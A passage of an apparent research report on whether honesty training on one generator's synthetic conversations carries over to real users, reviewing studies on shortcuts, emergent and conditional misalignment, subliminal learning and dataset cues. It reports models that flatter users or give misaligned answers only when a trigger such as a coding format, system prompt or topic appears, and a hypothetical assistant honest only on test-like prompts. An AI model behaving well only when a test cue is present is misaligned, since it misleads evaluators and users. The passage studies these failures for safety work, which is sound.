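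The classifier's figure is only a lower bound on d, as the 2010 paper points out, because a better classifier might separate the domains further. A developer whose classifier can't tell generated prompts from real ones therefore can't conclude that the two are alike. Even a true distance of zero would not be enough if λ were large. Suppose a developer rewrote the test prompts until they matched real ones perfectly. If any list of weaknesses counted as honest by the generator's standard, but real users needed to know whether the letter was good enough to send, no single rule would meet both standards.

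The theory also doesn't fit this case exactly, because it covers classifiers with two possible answers, while a language model writes free text. One can count each reply as either honest or flattering, but the bound is then more of an analogy than a theorem about the assistant.

### A loose bound does not show that transfer fails

The bound holds for every rule the classifier could learn, including the shortcut, so it must allow for the shortcut's failures even when the model has learned the general rule. Real models can do much better than the bound guarantees.

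*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* tested its theory on a program that labels parts of speech. The researchers trained the program on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the distance between the two kinds of text was 1.796, close to the maximum, and the program mislabelled 25.3% of the biomedical words. Compressing the features at random cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56.1%, because it hid the difference between the texts and also destroyed information the program needed to recognise a noun. A third method, designed to keep the features that work the same way in both kinds of text, had a distance of 0.211 and the lowest error, 21.6%.

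The distance is still informative when other things are equal. In the 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews and tested them on clothing reviews. Classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors. Ben-David and colleagues also warn against reading their plotted bound as an estimate of the true error, since the distance alone was well above one half for book and DVD reviews. So a developer who measures a distance of 1.96 can't treat the test score as a guarantee of how the model will behave in real use, and still has to find that out.

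### Many rules with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the problem without referring to any particular shortcut in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same way, because x = 5, y = 5 and x = 1, y = 9 both satisfy it.

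To show that this happens in practice, they retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained each system several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The copies had nearly the same held-out scores but differed on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. Some copies had learned different shortcuts.

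So the invented developer could train two models on the same 9,500 conversations, and both could score 96% but have different values of p₀. If the developer checks the first model on natural prompts and finds it honest, they still need to check the second.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a model can't get the best score without using the incidental feature. Their example of structural failure is a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes using information that the photograph didn't show, so the ink improved the classifier's predictions. In an underspecified problem, a model that ignores the incidental feature can score just as well, because the data lack the cases that would distinguish it from a model that uses the feature. D'Amour and colleagues compare this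 to a "lack of positivity", the term in causal inference for combinations of circumstances that never occur in the data.

A same-generator test contains no user who wants praise but doesn't write like the generator, so a model that relies on the generator's style as a shortcut can pass. An honest model would pass too, so a pass is compatible with full success. Whether success is likely depends on which of the possible rules training tends to produce.

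### When would training favour the shortcut?

The following argument is theoretical. Suppose the developer fine-tunes only on the generator's conversations, and every one carries the fingerprint and contains only honest replies. The rules "be honest" and "be honest if the message reads like the generator's" then fit the data equally well. The second rule needs an extra condition that never improves a prediction, so training does not reward the model for conditioning on the fingerprint.

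Suppose the developer mixes the same conversations with ordinary ones in which assistants often flatter. The rule "be honest" mispredicts many of the ordinary conversations. The fingerprint is a good way to tell the two sets apart, and a model that does so can predict honesty in the first and flattery in the second. In the terms of D'Amour and colleagues, the failure is now structural, because the shortcut fits the training data better than the general rule.

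In a toy example, the log-odds of an honest reply, ln(p/(1−p)), are a + b·F, where F is 1 for prompts with the fingerprint and 0 for the rest. Here a is a general tendency to be honest, and b is an extra tendency tied to the fingerprint. At the start a = −0.41 and b = 0, so the model is honest 40% of the time on all prompts. Reaching 96% on the generator's prompts requires a + b = 3.18, and any values of a and b with that sum meet the requirement.

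Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the error. With only the generator's data, F is always 1, so a and b have the same effect and rise by the same amount. When the model reaches 96% honesty on the generator's prompts, a is 1.39, which means 80% honesty on prompts without the fingerprint. The model could fit the data without using the fingerprint, but b accounts for half of the total increase because the fingerprint is always present. If the fingerprint were made up of nine separate habits, each with its own b, they would account for nine tenths of the increase, and honesty on prompts without the fingerprint would be 49%.

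If we add ordinary conversations with 40% honest replies, the best fit is a = −0.41 and b = 3.58, whatever the proportions of the mix. This is exactly the shortcut, with 96% honesty on the generator's prompts and 40% on all others. We shouldn't apply these percentages to a real language model, which has billions of parameters and has already learned a lot about honesty. But the toy model suggests that training on the generator's data alone should produce partial transfer, and that adding ordinary data that lacks the behaviour should reduce that transfer.

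Much depends on what the ordinary data contains. Conversations in which the assistant is honest with natural users would raise a and weaken the shortcut. Arithmetic problems should matter less because they give the assistant little opportunity to flatter.

### Evidence from mixed training data

The closest test of this argument uses a bad disposition. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated contexts. The researchers trained models on different mixes of ordinary, harmless chats and programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Each question was asked with and without a coding cue, an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

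Without the cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mixture, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the cue, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was. At these proportions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time without the cue and up to 43.3% with it. For comparison, Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results for GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, in which a coding context raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

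This is the pattern the toy model suggests. Training on the narrow data alone produced the behaviour even on prompts without the cue, though less strongly than on prompts with it. Adding a small share of ordinary data nearly eliminated the behaviour on prompts without the cue but left much of it on prompts with the cue. Dubiński and colleagues similarly hypothesise that the model reduces its training error partly by changing its overall tendencies and partly by learning tendencies tied to a context, and that ordinary data mainly counteracts the overall change.

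The order of training also matters. When GPT-4o was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats, its rate of misaligned answers with the cue fell to 0.41%. This was still about ten times the rate without the cue, but far below the rates for the mixtures.

The experiment is weaker evidence about generator fingerprints, because code differs from chat in subject and purpose as well as style, which makes it a much more obvious cue than one model's habits of wording. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found an effect from a subtler difference. A few well-behaved examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect came from a difference in response length between two sets of training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. The incidental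 difference in length had made it look as though the model's disposition had changed.

### Is the fingerprint the simpler rule?

Another reason to expect shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the right answer perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced a network's performance to about the level of guessing, while scrambling the complex ones made no difference, which showed that the network had ignored the complex features completely.

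A generator's fingerprint is simple in this sense, since a classifier can identify it largely from the frequencies of ordinary words. Judging whether a business plan is good requires much more than word frequencies. If a model has to separate honest conversations from flattering ones, as it does with mixed data, simplicity bias makes it more likely to rely on the fingerprint than on the quality of the plan.

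When all the training data comes from one generator, the model has no second group of messages to distinguish from the generator's, and "be honest" is a simpler rule than "be honest if the message reads like the generator's". Simplicity bias then favours either the general rule or a different shortcut. For example, the model could learn to list three weaknesses in every reply, which is simpler than assessing the work. It would pass a test in which every invented plan has at least three weaknesses, but it would also tell someone with a good cover letter to fix three things.

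It is unclear how far this research applies to language models. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and rigorously establish the bias, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

Fine-tuned language models don't always take an available shortcut. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on data with incidental patterns, such as a date in the correct answer, that appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The higher share often reduced accuracy on broader tests, but in some tasks it made little difference, and in a few cases accuracy rose.

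### The case for the general rule

Before fine-tuning, a language model has already been trained on many descriptions of honest and dishonest people. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen an existing tendency towards honesty more easily than it builds a new one that depends on the style of the prompt. In the toy model, most of the change would then be in *a*. If *a* accounted for nine tenths of the change, honesty on prompts without the fingerprint would reach 94%.

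The main evidence for this view is emergent misalignment, where the narrow rule would be enough to fit the training data but the model often learns something broader. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule for one of their datasets. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data as well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also partly predict a model's behaviour on a given question from its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt), recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. How far a behaviour spreads thus seems to depend on what the model learned earlier as well as on the new data. Dubiński and colleagues cite a related finding by Soligo and others that narrow fine-tuning produces broad misalignment by default, and that broad and narrow misalignment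 have distinct representations inside the model.

This evidence has problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, and that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied. The misalignment also spreads only partly, as the 20% and 65% for GPT-4o show. A model that easily generalises from writing insecure code to broad misalignment may not generalise as easily from withholding praise from novelists to being honest with everyone.

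The two sides are compatible if models tend to learn the general rule when the fine-tuning data is uniform, but become more likely to learn the shortcut when other data contradicts the rule. That would be a problem for most developers, because synthetic honesty data is usually one part of a larger mixture. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that turns a base model into an assistant as a collection of separate chunks, each made for a particular purpose and with its own incidental patterns.

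Murray and colleagues give an example close to the developer's problem. The training data for the open model Tülu 3 included about 250 examples that corrected false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to correct true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained it with different numbers of these examples, and with added examples in which the claim was true and the assistant accepted it. Either removing corrections or adding true claims made the model less likely to deny true facts. All the retrained models rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so every one of them would have passed a test made up only of false claims.

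## What else does a model learn from one generator's text?

Fine-tuning trains the model on every token of the generator's replies, so the model should pick up the generator's way of writing along with whatever it learns about honesty.

### The generator's style

Two fine-tuning experiments in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* support this. In one, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two models' answers fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. In the other, they fine-tuned two copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5, one on Llama's answers to a set of prompts and the other on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. A classifier then distinguished the two copies' answers with 98.9% accuracy.

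The style of these models therefore depended much more on whose answers they had learned from than on their pre-training. Base models have no settled way of answering users, which probably makes them easy to influence. Adding 9,500 honesty conversations to a finished assistant would probably change its style less.

Text from several generators might leave a weaker mark on a model than text from one. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, using Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers. They made one synthetic version in which a Llama 3.1 model wrote all the new answers, and another in which four models from different companies each wrote some of them. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 on each version and on the human answers.

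To compare the copies, they had the original Llama predict the text that each copy wrote, and computed its perplexity:

exp(−(1/n) Σ log π(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎))

Here n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own answers, 1.26 on the single-source copy's, 1.38 on the four-source copy's and 2.68 on those of the copy trained on human answers. The single-source copy was also worse than the four-source copy at predicting human-written answers. Using four generators widened the model's range a little, but the range was still much narrower than that of the copy trained on human answers.

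A serious limitation of this comparison is that the single source was always a Llama model. The single-source copy was therefore trained largely on its own family's style, and we can't tell how text from a single unrelated generator would have affected it. Schaffelder and Gatt also point out that their four generators differed in safety training and response style, so the effects may not come from diversity itself.

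### Style that survives later training

Inherited style can reveal a model's teacher, as it did in the tests of ATLAS. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues posed the problem of picking the teacher from a list of candidates and proposed using part-of-speech patterns as evidence. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) reports that the probabilities of individual sentences can also identify the teacher to some extent.

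*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) developed the parts-of-speech idea into a method called SCOUT. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, so "a strong opening" becomes "determiner, adjective, noun", and counts the runs of three to five labels. It averages the counts into a profile for each candidate teacher and discards patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. It then checks whether the student's answers are closer to one teacher's profile than the other candidates' answers usually are.

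SCOUT was tested on twelve public models descended from two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. Ten of the twelve had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more of R1's text. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, whether the test prompts were maths problems or everyday requests. It did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two original Qwen base models, which had not been trained on R1's answers. The earlier classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues recognised nine of the twelve on maths problems but only one on everyday requests.

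A developer therefore can't rely on later training to remove the generator's style. Distillation was a major part of these models' training, though, so a few thousand honesty conversations in a large mixture would probably leave a fainter trace.

Inherited style could also raise q, the share of real prompts that carry the fingerprint in the earlier formula. In a long conversation, the model's own earlier replies are part of the text it responds to. If those replies are in the generator's style, the conversation will resemble the training data even when the user writes nothing like the generator. A model that had learned the shortcut might then flatter the owner of the cover letter in its first reply and be more honest by the fifth. This is an inference from how chat models work, and it needs testing.

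### Subliminal learning

A generator can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this effect, called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls." The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The student often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

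Inherited style is present in the text, and any model can learn it, as Qwen did from Llama and Gemma. Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student share a base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Let θ be the weights of the shared base model and θ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is small. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If we train the student to match the teacher by reducing the squared difference, the first step of gradient descent moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to

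Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the first step never moves the student farther from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because the same weight can play a different role in each model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared base matters, using small models whose pre-training they could compare. They counted a training run as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When the student and teacher were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs showed transfer, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and order of training data, 19% did, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia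 and OLMo, which have different architectures, was similarly rare and weak. Most of the effect therefore depends on a shared base, although weak transfer can occur without one.

The same holds for a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), subliminal learning raised the letter-counting score of a student based on the same Qwen model as its teacher from about 27% to almost 60%. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%.

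Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They suggest that the teacher's system prompt acts like a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector because doing so makes the number lists easier to predict. Vectors from one model helped most in predicting that model's own text, which would explain why the trait seldom passes to a model from another family.

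The signal that carries a trait can still resemble a fingerprint. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Traits cross between model families more easily in ordinary prose than in numbers, but Feng and colleagues report that such prose contained subtle traces of the teacher's preference, which people and language models could often spot.

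For the invented developer, this channel matters most if the generator and the assistant are built on the same base model, as when a company generates data with an earlier version of its own assistant. If the generator is honest, the channel could even help, because the assistant might take on some of that honesty directly, whether or not users write like the generator.

A trait acquired this way can also depend on a cue, which qualifies that hope. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When the test used the same system prompt, up to 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. About 13% did with no system prompt, and less than 1% did with Qwen's usual system prompt.

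They concluded that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. Feng and colleagues dispute this. They did find the effect much stronger with LoRA. Students named the cat as their favourite in 87% of answers under the most restricted version and 3% under full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also transferred the trait when they used far more data, and other methods that restrict training also strengthened the effect.

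### Cues that belong to one dataset

*Chunky Post-Training*, by Murray and colleagues, shows that models learn to rely on obvious cues, such as a system prompt, and also on cues that their developers never noticed. The researchers searched for prompts that made Tülu 3 behave oddly, then looked for the cause in its public training data. They had a language model describe every training prompt and answer in ten short phrases. Given an odd answer, their tool finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts the features that the matching prompts share.

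Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formally worded questions about language. Of the 1,000 descriptions closest to "provides extensive code examples", 831 belonged to prompts with highly formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those in a single coding dataset. The model had apparently learned to associate elaborate wording with code. Murray and colleagues didn't retrain the model without these prompts, so the evidence for this example is correlational.

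This is the case in their study that comes closest to a generator's fingerprint. *DynamixSFT* (2025) lists the coding set in Tülu 3's data as Evol CodeAlpaca, with 107,000 examples, and credits it to the researchers behind *WizardCoder*. Their technique adapts Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrites simple instructions step by step into more complex ones. So a language model very likely produced the formal wording, but it is unclear which one. The request to make each task more complex may also have encouraged that wording, in which case the wording reflects the method as much as the generator.

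Other cues came from the format of a task. Tülu 3's training data includes exercises in extracting information from a passage, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and short answers such as "YES". Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench benchmark in this format without changing the problems or asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering with a single word instead of showing its working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which hadn't been trained on these exercises, barely changed in accuracy or answer length. Tülu 3's training probably caused the drop, since a format that simply made the questions harder should have hurt both models. The cue was a task template, which a person or any generator could have written.

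Notation can work in the same way. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets has LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. 65% of its answers use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it makes up the results. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths problems made Tülu 3 use the library 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

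The clearest causal test involved a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its solutions to two-part maths problems. The phrase ends 93% of the training answers to such problems, and the numbering of the parts is the cue for it. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from the training answers, the model never used it. When they mixed answers with and without it, the model's use of it varied with the mixture.

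They also extended the experiment in which Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The 250 or so examples that led to this behaviour belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of the set lowered how often the model denied true claims overall. So the behaviour had two sources, a general tendency to contradict people and a response to one form of question, much like a and b in the toy model.

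Neither larger models nor later training eliminated the habits that Murray and colleagues measured. The habits appeared in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict.

Extra context did weaken the habits. Tülu 3 denied true claims most often when the question stood alone. Almost any earlier exchange made denials less frequent, even one in which the assistant had denied something. If the invented assistant's honesty is a similar habit, it may be strongest in reply to a short opening message, like those in the test, and weaker late in a long conversation.

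Commercial models have similar quirks. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Since Anthropic's training data isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether this quirk came from a generator, a template or something else.

### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

The same mechanism can keep a test from detecting a bad disposition. Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for models that behave well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembles their training data. A coding format triggered the bad behavior in models trained on the mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat, and the researchers' other experiments found a variety of triggers.

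In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4.1 write recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and normal recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they asked it how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and when the user said they felt bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

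The same generator wrote both kinds of recipe, so its fingerprint could not distinguish the harmful ones, and the model relied on the subject instead. If the invented developer uses the same generator for the ordinary conversations in the training mixture as for the honest ones, the fingerprint no longer predicts honesty, but the model may still find another feature that does, such as a user who mentions a novel.

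In another experiment, users said they needed insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on these requests seemed well behaved on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions. GPT-4o barely showed the effect (0.3%). The cue was the stated purpose of the request, which appeared in many different wordings in the training data.

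A cue can also trigger trained behaviour regardless of the cue's meaning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the odd answers from changing the model's general behaviour by providing a reason for them in the prompt. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but almost always did with the training prompt. Many also did so with the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of its words with the original but has the opposite meaning. Results varied greatly between copies trained the same way. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", for example, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and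 others did so 90% of the time.

In these experiments the cue was a subject, a purpose or a system prompt. In one comparison, Dubiński and colleagues also varied which model wrote the training answers. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer the same 6,000 trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers. When that system prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and about 22% of the time after training on Qwen's.

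Training the model on its own answers also removed the effect of harmless system prompts that resembled the original. The benefit was also large for DeepSeek-V3.1, but Qwen3-32B did not benefit. In another series of experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, the misbehaviour tied to the cue became more frequent as the training answers became less probable under the model being trained.

This matters when choosing a generator, because text in another model's style may push the trained model further from its usual behaviour and tie more of that change to the training context. However, the evidence covers only a few models and one kind of bad behaviour. The cue was still the system prompt, so the evidence doesn't show that a model can treat the style of the user's message as the cue.

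### When good training data causes harm in another context

A behaviour can spread to the wrong prompts even when the training data is harmless. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on advice that was appropriate in its context. In one dataset, the assistant recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, and in another, keeping or sharing research data. A third described dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, in factual contexts. They then tested the models on questions about the treatment of men and women, users' private data and people's physical safety.

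Before training, 0.6% to 3.4% of the models' answers about gender were misaligned, depending on the model. After training on animal breeding, 29.2% to 51.1% were. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. The increase for physical safety was smaller, especially in the two Llama models, which already did badly before training. Scores on broader alignment tests hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those would have missed the problem.

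Bakman and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the training examples and test questions in pairs, and another model then made the questions harder. The test therefore shares a generator with the training data, though it measures a harmful side effect instead of the intended disposition. The shared fingerprint might have helped the behaviour carry over, for instance from breeding to hiring, and made the problem look worse than it would with natural prompts.

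When they had a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reword the privacy questions as differently as possible, the misalignment became less frequent but stayed well above its original level. Removing the 20 words that did most to trigger the learned answers had a similar or slightly larger effect. Wording therefore accounts for part of the increase. But the paraphrases came from a GPT model, and the earlier experiments with source classifiers showed that a paraphrase can keep much of the original generator's fingerprint.

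Comparisons between subjects are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the data for all three, yet training on privacy raised misalignment on the gender questions by less than three percentage points in every model. The largest increase across subjects was about 11 points, in a Llama model trained on physical safety and tested on privacy. A shared generator was not enough to produce the large increases. This evidence is limited, though, because a habit of recommending that people keep data has little bearing on whom to promote.

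The effect also occurred with training data that no language model wrote. Bakman and colleagues selected 391 examples from Dolly in which the assistant chooses between options, such as vehicles to avoid because they might get a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples were more likely than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which job applicants to avoid. The test questions followed the structure of the selected examples, so structure is a more likely cue here than a generator's style.

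Measurements inside the models support a similar conclusion. Before fine-tuning, the test questions produced activations much like those of the training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most settings. But the measurements don't show where the similarity comes from, because the researchers compared GPT-5.6 Sol's questions with questions from Dolly and a safety benchmark, which differ in subject and structure as well as in author.

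The evidence for the proposed remedy has a related weakness. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 privacy examples did not reliably help. Adding just 50 questions from the privacy test, with good answers by GPT-5.6 Sol, brought misalignment down to its original level. But the researchers took those 50 at random from the test set and measured the improvement on the remaining questions. The 50 examples may have taught the models to respect users' privacy in general, or only when answering questions like those GPT-5.6 Sol writes.

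## How much does a shared author raise test scores?

The clearest measurements of this advantage come from tests that people wrote. Paid crowdworkers produced many of the language datasets of the 2010s, and a few workers often wrote most of the examples in a dataset. Splitting such a dataset at random puts the same workers' examples in both the training and test sets, just as the hypothetical developer's split puts one generator's conversations in both.

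### Crowdworkers in both halves of a dataset

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three of these datasets using BERT. For OpenBookQA, 84 workers turned science facts into 5,457 multiple-choice questions. For CommonsenseQA, 132 workers wrote about 11,000 questions on everyday knowledge. For MNLI, 380 workers wrote about 400,000 sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

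BERT could identify many of the most prolific workers from their writing. Its F1 was 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the top five in MNLI. Adding the writer's identity to the model's input raised accuracy by 4.2 points on OpenBookQA and 1.6 on MNLI, so a worker's habits gave some indication of the right answer. The 1.7-point rise on CommonsenseQA could have been chance.

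The researchers then removed certain workers' questions from the training data and tested the model only on those workers' questions. They compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of five groups of five less prolific workers. The group with the largest drop had written only about 44 questions, so that figure is imprecise. Accuracy fell for only two of five similar groups in CommonsenseQA, by up to 10 points, and for three of five in MNLI, by up to 5 points.

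A drop like this may occur because the model is unfamiliar with the new workers or because those workers write harder questions. To tell these apart, Geva and colleagues tested the model on each of the five most prolific workers in turn, after moving 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's questions into the training set. They removed other questions at random to keep the training set the same size. Training on a few of a worker's questions should help a lot with the rest if the problem was unfamiliarity, but make little difference if the questions were just hard.

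In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five workers when training included some of their questions. In OpenBookQA, 10% of a worker's questions was 36 to 131 examples. Accuracy rose even for the two most prolific CommonsenseQA workers. Without training on any of their questions, the model had already scored higher on them than on the random split. Their questions were probably easy, which had hidden the loss of accuracy from an unfamiliar author.

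The extra examples may have taught the model a worker's favourite topics as well as their style, and the experiment cannot separate the two. This hardly matters when the same generator wrote the training data and the test, because a generator's fingerprint includes both topics and style.

MNLI accuracy barely changed when the researchers added examples, so difficulty probably explains most of the differences between its workers. Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and more even distribution of work made the model robust. A model trained on the work of hundreds of writers loses little accuracy when one of them is missing. The invented developer's 9,500 training conversations all come from a single writer, so that case is closer to OpenBookQA than to MNLI. However, BERT is tiny by current standards, and a modern model might depend less on a writer's habits.

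### Models that write their own translation tests

Researchers studying tests written by language models have mostly asked whether a model scores better on a test it wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined this for translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages that the models know less well (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), with instructions that varied the topic, length and style. All three models then translated every text into English, and the researchers ranked the three translations of each text and averaged the ranks.

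They define a model's self-bias as

biasᵢ = θᵢᵢ − (1/(n−1)) Σ θᵢₒ

Here θᵢₒ is the average rank of model i on model o's test, the sum runs over the other models, and n is 3. Since rank 1 is the best, a negative bias means the model does better on its own test than on the others'. In Bemba, for example, Claude's average rank was 1.17 on its own test, 1.64 on Gemini's and 1.93 on GPT-4.1's. Its bias was therefore 1.17 − 1.785, or about −0.62.

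In that example Claude had also scored the translations. To separate writing from scoring, the researchers had an independent program called MetricX-QE score translations of the models' texts, and had the models score translations of texts that people had written. These are the averages over the four languages:

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
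| Scored the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the test and scored it | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the test alone gave each model some advantage. When the models also did the scoring, the advantage grew for all three, slightly for GPT-4.1 and about sixfold for Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, but their effects don't simply add. GPT-4.1's bias was larger when it only scored translations of human texts than when it both wrote and scored the test, though the texts were different.

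The formula also treats the other two models' rankings as correct. If Gemini's test favours Gemini, it lowers Claude's rank, and Claude's own test then appears to favour Claude more than it does. Some of each model's measured bias may therefore come from the other two models' biases.

To find out why writing the test helps, the researchers measured how much the texts resembled one another. They used chrF, which scores two texts by the sequences of characters they share. For each text they found the five most similar texts by the same model, on any topic, and averaged the five scores:

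chrF@K = (1/K) Σ chrFₖ, with K = 5

They repeated this with the texts from every other model. In Bemba, the averages were 35.8 to 38.6 for texts from the same model and 31.6 to 36.4 for texts from different models. Every model's texts were, on average, closer to each other than to any other model's texts.

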